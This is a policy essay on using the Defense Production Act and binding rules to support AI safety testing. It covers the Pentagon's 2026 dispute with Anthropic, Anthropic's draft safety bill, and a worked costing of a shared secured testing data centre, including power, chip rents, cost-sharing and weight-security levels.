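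Nobody can separate the effect of the order from that of the contract, because we can't observe what General Motors would have done without an order. The company's early start suggests that it would have made some ventilators anyway. The contract probably mattered more than the threat of compulsion, since it would be hard to justify building 30,000 machines without knowing who would pay for them.

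The companies delivered all the ventilators they had promised, but most arrived after the spring emergency. By then, doctors had learned to treat many patients without ventilators, and the government put much of the later output into storage. It also ended an order with Philips after receiving about 12,300 of the 43,000 machines planned. Even with willing companies, an existing design and compulsory powers, the effort took five months, which was too long to meet much of the original need.

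### What orders do badly

All three cases involved goods that someone already knew how to make or move. The government can order a cloud company to supply a million chip-hours to safety researchers, and anyone can check whether the company did. Ordering a developer to discover a reliable test for deception wouldn't be useful, because the developer could assign 200 engineers to the problem, make an honest effort and still not find one. An official would have trouble telling that failure from a lack of effort.

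The Act's record with industry is uneven too. In *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*, Schadlow (2025) concludes that the Act has filled gaps in particular emergencies but has had mixed results in making lasting improvements to defence industries. The second finding is more relevant to an AI testing centre, which would need lasting support.

Broad powers also outlive the purpose for which Congress granted them. In July 2025 Congress set aside $1 billion for purchases under the Act. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that the Energy Department has since offered the following from that fund:

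- up to $425 million for 13 coal-fired power plants
- up to $75 million for a coal export terminal
- up to $50 million for electricity transmission in Virginia and West Virginia
- $42 million for a gas pipeline

Together these total up to $592 million. Shortly before the November election, officials announced several projects alongside Republican politicians, some of whom were in close races.

The US Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced up to $150 million more for oil refineries in October. The administration expected this to lower fuel prices, but CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026) reported that experts were sceptical.

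Officials defend the spending by saying that the armed forces need secure energy, which is partly true. Biden had used the same title for clean-energy technology, and some members of Congress objected to that as well. Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act* that presidents of both parties have stretched "national defense" to subsidise industries they favour. A later president could likewise use a fund for AI safety to pay for ordinary data centres.

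Courts can limit compulsion, but a company may have to wait for a ruling. In April 1952, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. He didn't use the Defense Production Act, and the Supreme Court ruled eight weeks later, very fast for a major case, that he had no authority to take the mills.

### The threat to Anthropic

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until that Friday to let the armed forces use its AI model, Claude, without the company's restrictions. Anthropic refused to allow Claude's use in fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The Pentagon said it had no interest in either but wouldn't let a company dictate its operational decisions.

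Officials threatened to cancel Anthropic's contract and label the company a supply-chain risk, or to compel it under the Defense Production Act. The Associated Press reported that some people thought it contradictory to call Claude a danger to the armed forces while insisting that the forces couldn't do without it.

The legal question depended on what the Pentagon would order. *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the Defense Production Act*, a Volokh Conspiracy post excerpting an analysis by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, distinguishes two possible demands. The government might want the existing model without the limits in Anthropic's contract, or it might want Anthropic to retrain the model to remove learned restrictions.

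A supplier can refuse a rated order for something it doesn't make. The Pentagon could argue that Claude without the contract limits was the same product on different terms. Anthropic could answer that it had never sold unrestricted military use, and that a customer who rejects its standard terms has no right to the product. Rozenshtein considers this point contested. Requiring Anthropic to retrain Claude would be a more extreme demand, closer to ordering a company to develop a new product.

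Joel Dodge, an industrial-policy lawyer at Vanderbilt University, told the Associated Press that the government had never used the Act to make a company produce something it considered unsafe or to dictate a company's terms of service. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected a lawsuit if neither side gave way.

By Thursday the Pentagon's spokesman was threatening only to end the contract and apply the supply-chain label. When Anthropic still refused, the Pentagon applied the label. Anthropic then sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes.

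Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* reports that a federal judge in California found no credible threat behind the label and ruled that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising its position in the negotiations. But a divided appeals panel in Washington allowed the Pentagon to exclude Claude from its supply chain. Anthropic asked that court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

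The Pentagon never carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, so no court has decided whether the act could have forced the company to comply. The dispute over the Pentagon's other threat was still in court in mid-October, nearly eight months after the ultimatum. Compulsion can therefore be slower than bargaining when a company is willing to challenge it in court.

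The case also gives developers a reason to be wary of shared facilities. Those that placed copies of their models in a secured government laboratory for safety testing might fear that officials would later demand the models for other uses. A contract limiting how the laboratory could use the models would provide some reassurance, but Anthropic's dispute was about such limits.

### Binding rules that companies have requested

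Unlike a priority rating, a general safety law would apply the same duties to every large developer and last until Congress changed it, as the mandatory electricity standards do. The Trump administration has preferred to let companies regulate themselves.

The White House's AI plan of July 2025 argued that the technology was too important to burden with bureaucracy at such an early stage. On this view, officials who write detailed rules now will probably choose the wrong ones, and the resulting delay could help China. Companies also know more about their own models than regulators do. The White House accord took effect without a vote in Congress, and its signatories have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December. A law passed in September might not have put any auditors in place by then.

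The main weakness in this argument is that a company that ignored the accord would face no legal penalty. The administration's two strongest measures against Anthropic this year came after the company refused to loosen its restrictions. A developer might reasonably conclude that officials care more about access to its models than about caution in using them.

Anthropic has drafted a federal law and shared it with members of Congress, and OpenAI called in September for mandatory national rules. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Anthropic draft would require developers to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators registered with the department would regularly review each developer and would have to report an imminent danger within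 72 hours.

The government could block a model only if the Commerce Department persuaded a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable risk of very serious harm in the near future. The draft sets the threshold at more than $1 billion in losses or more than 50 people killed or badly hurt. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control.

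Critics suspect that companies request regulation to burden their competitors. David Sacks and the FTC's chair have both made versions of this accusation. The suspicion is reasonable, since a company that drafts a law will rarely choose terms that would ruin its own business.

Under the framework that Anthropic published in June, the rules would cover only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. Most of the burden would therefore fall on Anthropic and its largest rivals. If complying cost $10 million a year, a developer just above the revenue threshold would pay about 2% of its AI revenue, and a small start-up would pay nothing.

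Other terms are more obviously useful to Anthropic. The law would override some state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, so the company would face one set of requirements. It would also bar federal agencies other than the Commerce Department from suspending a model. That could protect the public from politically motivated bans, but it would be especially valuable to Anthropic, which is in a legal fight with the Pentagon.

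Anthropic's self-interest is a good reason to read the details closely, but it doesn't make the proposal wrong. Companies that expect to behave carefully benefit when the law makes careless rivals do the same, and so does the public. A stronger version might keep the outside evaluators but lower the threshold for stopping a release, and let states add rules where the federal law is weak.

The draft would also change the economics of shared testing. If every large developer needed regular outside reviews, evaluators would have dependable customers, and six developers might find it cheaper to pay for one well-equipped centre than for six small ones. Developers could no longer skip the tests, although the law wouldn't build the centre or decide how to share its cost.

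## A worked case: a shared data centre for safety testing

Suppose six developers sign an agreement to build a secured data centre with 20,000 AI chips, where outside evaluators can test the developers' models. They want it running within twelve months of signing. The project and the companies are invented, but most of the prices, power figures and waiting times are real and recent. The rest are labelled as assumptions.

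### Cost and power

The centre uses Nvidia's GB200, a recent chip sold in racks of 72. A rack draws about 120 kilowatts, according to Groww's *Everything that is built around the chips*. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, estimates that networking and other equipment add 14% to the power the servers need. Cooling, lighting and electrical losses add another 40% at peak. Epoch AI puts the typical construction cost at $44 million per megawatt (MW) of server power, including $30 million for computing equipment.

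| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Racks | 20,000 ÷ 72 | 278 |
| Server power | 278 × 120 kilowatts | 33.4 MW |
| All computing equipment | 33.4 × 1.14 | 38 MW |
| Whole site at peak | 38 × 1.4 | 53 MW |
| Chips, servers and networks | 33.4 × $30 million | $1.0 billion |
| Building, power and cooling | 33.4 × $14 million | $0.47 billion |
| Extra security construction | assumed | $0.25 billion |
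| Total | | $1.72 billion |

*How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports a slightly higher estimate from the brokerage Bernstein of $5.9 million per rack, including the rack's share of the building. At that price, 278 racks would cost $1.64 billion, or $1.89 billion with the security work. A budget of $1.8 billion is therefore reasonable.

Newer chips would cost much more. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* gives figures for Nvidia's next generation that work out at $13.2 million per rack, including its share of the building. The same number of racks would cost about $3.7 billion and need 78 MW. Each chip does more work, so the centre might need fewer, but members planning to test next year's models can't assume this year's budget will be enough.

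Chips lose their value within a few years, so the yearly cost has to include them. Epoch AI counts 24% of the purchase price of servers and 13% of that of buildings as a yearly cost, which covers replacement and the return investors expect.

| Yearly cost | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and networks | 24% of $1.0 billion | $240 million |
| Building, power and cooling | 13% of $0.47 billion | $61 million |
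| Security construction | 13% of $0.25 billion | $33 million |
| Electricity, maintenance, guards and staff | assumed | $90 million |
| Total | | $424 million |

Electricity is a small part of the cost. The chips aren't always busy, so the centre would draw about 31 MW on average. At Epoch's price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs about $22 million a year. An estimate based on Foxconn's power bill for a much larger site is about $69 million. Even the higher figure is less than a third of the yearly charge for the chips.

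The lifespan of the chips matters more. Epoch's total for an ordinary data centre rises by about half if the equipment lasts only three years. A centre that has to run the largest models of the day would probably replace its chips early.

### Dividing the bill

If the six firms share the $1.8 billion equally, each pays $300 million. They could also pay in proportion to revenue or to the computing power they own. The table uses invented figures for six firms with combined yearly revenue of $200 billion.

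| Company | Revenue | Share of the six firms' compute | Equal shares | By revenue | By compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $70 billion | 20% | $300 million | $630 million | $360 million |
| B | $60 billion | 15% | $300 million | $540 million | $270 million |
| C | $40 billion | 35% | $300 million | $360 million | $630 million |
| D | $20 billion | 20% | $300 million | $180 million | $360 million |
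| E | $8 billion | 8% | $300 million | $72 million | $144 million |
| F | $2 billion | 2% | $300 million | $18 million | $36 million |

Companies D, E and F pay least under the revenue rule, A and C under equal shares, and B under the compute rule. No rule is cheapest for more than half the members. Equal shares would cost F 15% of a year's revenue and A less than 0.5%, so F would probably reject that rule. A could reasonably reply that under the revenue rule it pays 35 times as much as F for a centre that both can use.

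The compute rule also reveals trade secrets, even if an accountant collects the figures and bills each company privately. C knows how many chips it owns, so a bill for 35% of the total cost would let it work out how many the other five own combined.

If one of six equal payers leaves, the other five owe $360 million each, which is $60 million or 20% more. Each share of the $90 million yearly running costs also rises by 20%, from $15 million to $18 million. The increase is 20% whatever the centre costs, because a fifth is 20% larger than a sixth. Under the revenue rule, the other shares rise by 1% if F leaves and by 54% if A leaves, so A could threaten to leave whenever it wanted something. An assurance contract would protect members from paying for a project that too few others join, but they would still need exit terms for the years after it opens.

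### What the chips could earn elsewhere

*Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracks the prices that cloud companies post for renting chips. It gives a median of $5.45 an hour for the newest group of chips in November 2026, compared with $2.12 in October 2024. At the 2026 price, the centre's 20,000 chips could earn $955 million by running for a year, or 175.2 million chip-hours. Each member's sixth would be worth $159 million a year.

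This figure is probably too high, since customers renting this many chips negotiate discounts. At 40% off, the chips would earn $573 million a year, or about $96 million per member. The total is still well above the $424 million annual cost of owning and running the whole centre, so a member that commits 3,333 chips gives up a profit as well as paying a cost.

Chip rents have been rising, though sources disagree about how fast. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) cites data from the price tracker Silicon Data showing that the rent for Nvidia's B200 rose from just under $5 an hour in January to between $5.50 and $5.80 in August. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* uses another company's data and reports a 120% rise for the same chip since January. The two measures may cover different kinds of contract. By either measure, lending chips costs a developer more now than in January.

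If rents rise by half, each member's sixth is worth $239 million a year at the posted price instead of $159 million. The benefit of the safety tests hasn't changed, so a member that was barely willing to take part in January may want to leave by August. It could earn about $60 million by taking its chips back for three months and renting them out, so the agreement would need a larger penalty to discourage this. Putting the chips in a separate joint company would avoid the problem.

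Buying new chips doesn't completely avoid the problem. The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs* reports a forecast that memory chips, which AI servers also need, will stay scarce through 2027. While supplies are limited, each server delivered to the centre leaves one fewer for members or other customers.

Still, 20,000 chips is a modest number for these companies. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes AI developers signing four- and five-year contracts for 50 or 100 MW of capacity at a time, or about 24,000 to 48,000 chips. The whole centre is smaller than one such contract. The six companies could spare the chips if they wanted to, although the smallest might find its one-sixth share hard to give up.

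### Three ways to open it

The quickest option is to use chips that members already have. If it takes one month to choose a hall and move other work out of it, then five months to isolate its network, install guards and vet staff, the centre could open in month six.

However, each developer's chips are in its own or its suppliers' buildings. To put 20,000 in one place, one member would probably have to give up a large hall, and the others would have to pay it or lend it chips elsewhere. Renting 20,000 chips for two years at the posted price would cost $1.9 billion, slightly more than building a centre. The other five members would also have to put their most valuable models in a rival's building.

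They would have trouble finding a neutral provider to rent from. In early April 2026, SemiAnalysis reported that chips available for immediate rental had sold out, and that customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September. Its staff found it hard to rent even 64 older chips. The shortage may have eased since, but the rise in rental prices suggests it has not.

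The second option is to lease an existing building and refit it. This estimate assumes two months to find a site and sign the lease, and three to strengthen walls and doors and separate the members' areas. Epoch AI allows 150 days from a finished roof to first operation, to fit out the interior, install racks and connect the network. With one more month for security tests, the centre opens in month eleven.

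That leaves one month to spare. If the racks arrive three months late, the centre opens in month fourteen and misses its deadline. In the spring, suppliers quoted waits of two to four months for new Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB200, so an order placed on the day of signing might arrive in time.

The schedule depends on the building already having 53 MW of live power that nobody else is using. If it lacks a large enough transformer, refitting takes about as long as building anew. A survey in the second quarter of 2025 found an average wait of 128 weeks, or more than 29 months, for power transformers, according to National Law Review's *The Grid's Bottleneck Isn't Just Money. It's Materials*. With an average wait and an assumed two months to install and test the transformer, a new centre would open in month 32 at the earliest.

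The survey is more than a year old, but the wait doesn't seem to be getting shorter. In July 2026 the lender CoBank found that some grid equipment took three or four years to arrive. *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock* (Trapnell, 2026) reports a warning from researchers at Johns Hopkins University that supplies of transformers and similar equipment could fall well behind demand as early as 2027.

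Getting permission to connect to the grid can take longer still. *Not just Nvidia* cites a consultancy's estimate that delays exceed eight years in some major developed markets. The head of the equipment maker Hitachi Energy told Mint in *Power equipment makers struggle to keep pace with India’s data centre boom* that a data centre takes one to three years to build, while the power system behind it can take about a decade. A 53 MW site is small by current standards, so it might wait less than the largest projects.

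| Route | Step that sets the date | First use |
|---|---|---|
| Members' existing chips | isolating and guarding the hall | month 6 |
| Leased building with live power | fitting out the building, if chips arrive in time | month 11 |
| New building | transformer or grid connection | month 32 or later |

Some companies build much faster than this. Quartz (2026) reports that xAI was aiming to bring Colossus 2 in Memphis to gigawatt scale, about twenty times the size of this centre, in 12 months. But Epoch's construction timelines start when satellite images or permits show that work has begun. A company may have ordered its transformers long before then, whereas a new joint centre would start with no orders.

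Generating power on site would avoid some of the wait for a grid connection. But RAND's *Supply Chain Vulnerabilities May Worsen Critical Electrical Equipment Bottlenecks* points out that it wouldn't avoid the equipment shortage, because on-site power plants need many of the same components.

### The pledge on electricity

Technology companies have made a voluntary promise about this bottleneck. On 4 March 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, as the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) confirms. Under the text in the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), the companies will:

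- build, bring or buy new power supply for their data centres and pay its full cost
- pay for the grid upgrades those centres need
- negotiate separate electricity rates, and pay them whether or not they use the power
- hire and train local people
- work with grid operators and, where possible, offer backup generators during shortages

Power Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades* found no enforcement mechanism in the pledge, and no sign of independent audits, penalties or an agreed way to judge whether a company has paid enough. Mondaq's *White House's "BYOG" Policy Creates Opportunities* adds that the pledge has no stated duration.

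More organisations have joined the pledge since March. By late July, the signatories included 23 governors and at least 187 companies, 55 of them electricity utilities (Boak and Daly, 2026, *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills*). But the pledge contains no megawatt totals or dates, so nobody can calculate a delivery rate from the number of signatures.

The companies have paid for a lot of electricity. The Clean Energy Buyers Association, whose members include large corporate buyers, says companies have contracted more than 127 gigawatts of clean power since 2014, of which at least 65.6 gigawatts are already operating. Its chief executive stressed in Biz New Orleans' *CEBA Points to Tech Investment Behind Ratepayer Pledge* that companies had been contributing for years. That is a fair defence of their record, but it also suggests they would have done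 much of what they pledged anyway.

Household bills are still rising. The government's October forecast put the average residential price at 18.2 cents per kilowatt-hour for 2026, up from 17.3 cents in 2025, according to Money Talks News' *Did Trump Keep His Promise to Cut Electricity Prices in Half*. Gas prices and grid repairs also affect bills, so the rise doesn't show that anyone broke the pledge.

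Better evidence on data centres comes from PJM, which runs the grid in 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC. PJM pays power plants to be available at future peaks, and customers share the cost. Hammer reports in *Data Centers Added $29 Billion to Power Bills in 13 States* that the official market monitor estimates demand from data centres added $29.4 billion to these payments over four auctions. Most of that came from auctions held before the pledge, but the estimate still shows how a data centre can pay its own bill in full and make electricity more expensive for its neighbours, because everyone is bidding for the same limited supply.

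Congress has considered putting part of the pledge into law. In September the House voted 417 to 3 for a bill that would require states to consider making large new customers pay for the grid upgrades they cause. States could reject this standard, as The Blaze's *The dirty secret behind Big Tech’s data center boom* (2026) complains. *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* (Howland, 2026) cites analysts who thought the bill would mostly reinforce rules that states were already adopting.

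The pledge settles who should pay for the shared centre's 53 MW of power but doesn't make that power available sooner. A member could help much more by handing over a building and an electricity contract it already has.

### Protecting six companies' models

Month eleven is realistic only for a moderately secure centre. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, defines five security levels by the strongest attacker a developer could probably stop.

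| Level | Attacks it should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | amateurs |
| SL2 | professional hackers making a moderate effort |
| SL3 | cybercrime groups and disloyal employees |
| SL4 | ordinary operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | top-priority operations by the most capable of those agencies |

The report identifies 38 distinct ways to steal weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report. An attacker needs only one to work, so a state agency that can't break into the network might bribe an engineer or tamper with a server before it arrives.

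A joint centre is a more attractive target than any one member's building. Suppose a foreign agency would spend $200 million to steal one frontier model. Six similar models might be worth only twice as much to it, but the agency could then justify spending $400 million to break into the shared site. Security that was enough for one company might fail against an attack with that budget.

The shared building also has more potential thieves inside. Assume each member has 20 people with access to it, and there are 30 outside evaluators. If a company tested its model in its own building, 50 people could get near it. In the shared building, 150 people could, and 100 of them would work for competitors. They could do damage without stealing the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give away some valuable methods.

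Six firms sharing a building can afford better guards and engineers than a small developer can alone. But members will keep the originals of their models at their own sites, so the copy in the centre gives thieves one more place to try. That adds some risk however good the guards are. Separate halls and networks would reduce the risk from rivals but would give up some of the savings from sharing.

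The members would probably want SL5 for their most capable unreleased models. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the attacker it is meant to stop as comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The draft standard requires a network with no outside connections. Models would run in even more isolated areas, on chips that accept only approved code, and cables would physically limit how much data can leave.

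Such rules are awkward for a centre meant to be open to outsiders. An evaluator who wanted to run a new test on a model would first need someone to check and approve the code. Only people with the highest level of vetting could enter the secure areas unescorted, and they would have to work in pairs. A team visiting for two weeks might spend much of that time waiting.

The draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that includes security engineers from frontier developers. The group formed in March 2025 and published the first version of the draft a year later. It aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, and focuses on work that companies can't add "on short notice", such as special buildings and chips with stronger protections. Chip makers need years to develop those protections, so extra money in 2026 won't make them available for a centre that opens in 2027. The group also hasn't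 settled whether private companies can vet staff well enough without the government's help.

Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* calls for a national effort to reach SL5. That seems more realistic than expecting six companies to reach it for one testing centre. Until then, the centre could aim for SL3 and exclude models that would be dangerous in a foreign government's hands, although those are the models that most need testing.

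### What would clear each bottleneck

In the table, goodwill means members' willingness to give up something they already have. The last column is a judgement based on the waiting times above and the outcomes of similar past requests.

| Bottleneck | Goodwill | Money | Legal permission | Government order | Within a year? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing the cost | yes | yes, if a sponsor pays part | no | possibly | yes |
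| Antitrust risk | no | no | yes | yes, if a law requires the work | yes, for testing |
| Chips | yes | partly | no | yes | yes |
| Building with live power | yes | yes, if one is available | no | partly | perhaps |
| New transformer | partly | rarely | no | partly | unlikely |
| New grid connection | no | partly | partly | partly | no |
| SL3 security | partly | yes | no | no | probably |
| SL5 security | no | no | partly | partly | no |

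Goodwill is most useful for chips and buildings, where one member could solve the problem in a week by giving up a data hall. Money would also work, but more slowly. A review letter would probably be enough to address antitrust concerns without a section 708 agreement.

A member could give the centre a transformer it had ordered for another site, but that would delay the other site. A priority rating could move the centre's order up the queue, but only at an American factory, and the orders delayed as a result might include those of hospitals or towns. Neither a rating nor money would get new transmission lines built in less than a year.

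The six could still open something useful by month six. They could start with 2,000 chips in one member's hall and test models already on sale, which developers have copied to many data centres. Meanwhile, they could order a transformer and begin designing a more secure building for 2029. The oil companies did something similar with their interim containment system.

The members might stop there, because by month six they would have a working centre to show the public and would still have most of the $1.8 billion left to pay. They should therefore pay for the transformer and the secure building's design on the day they sign.
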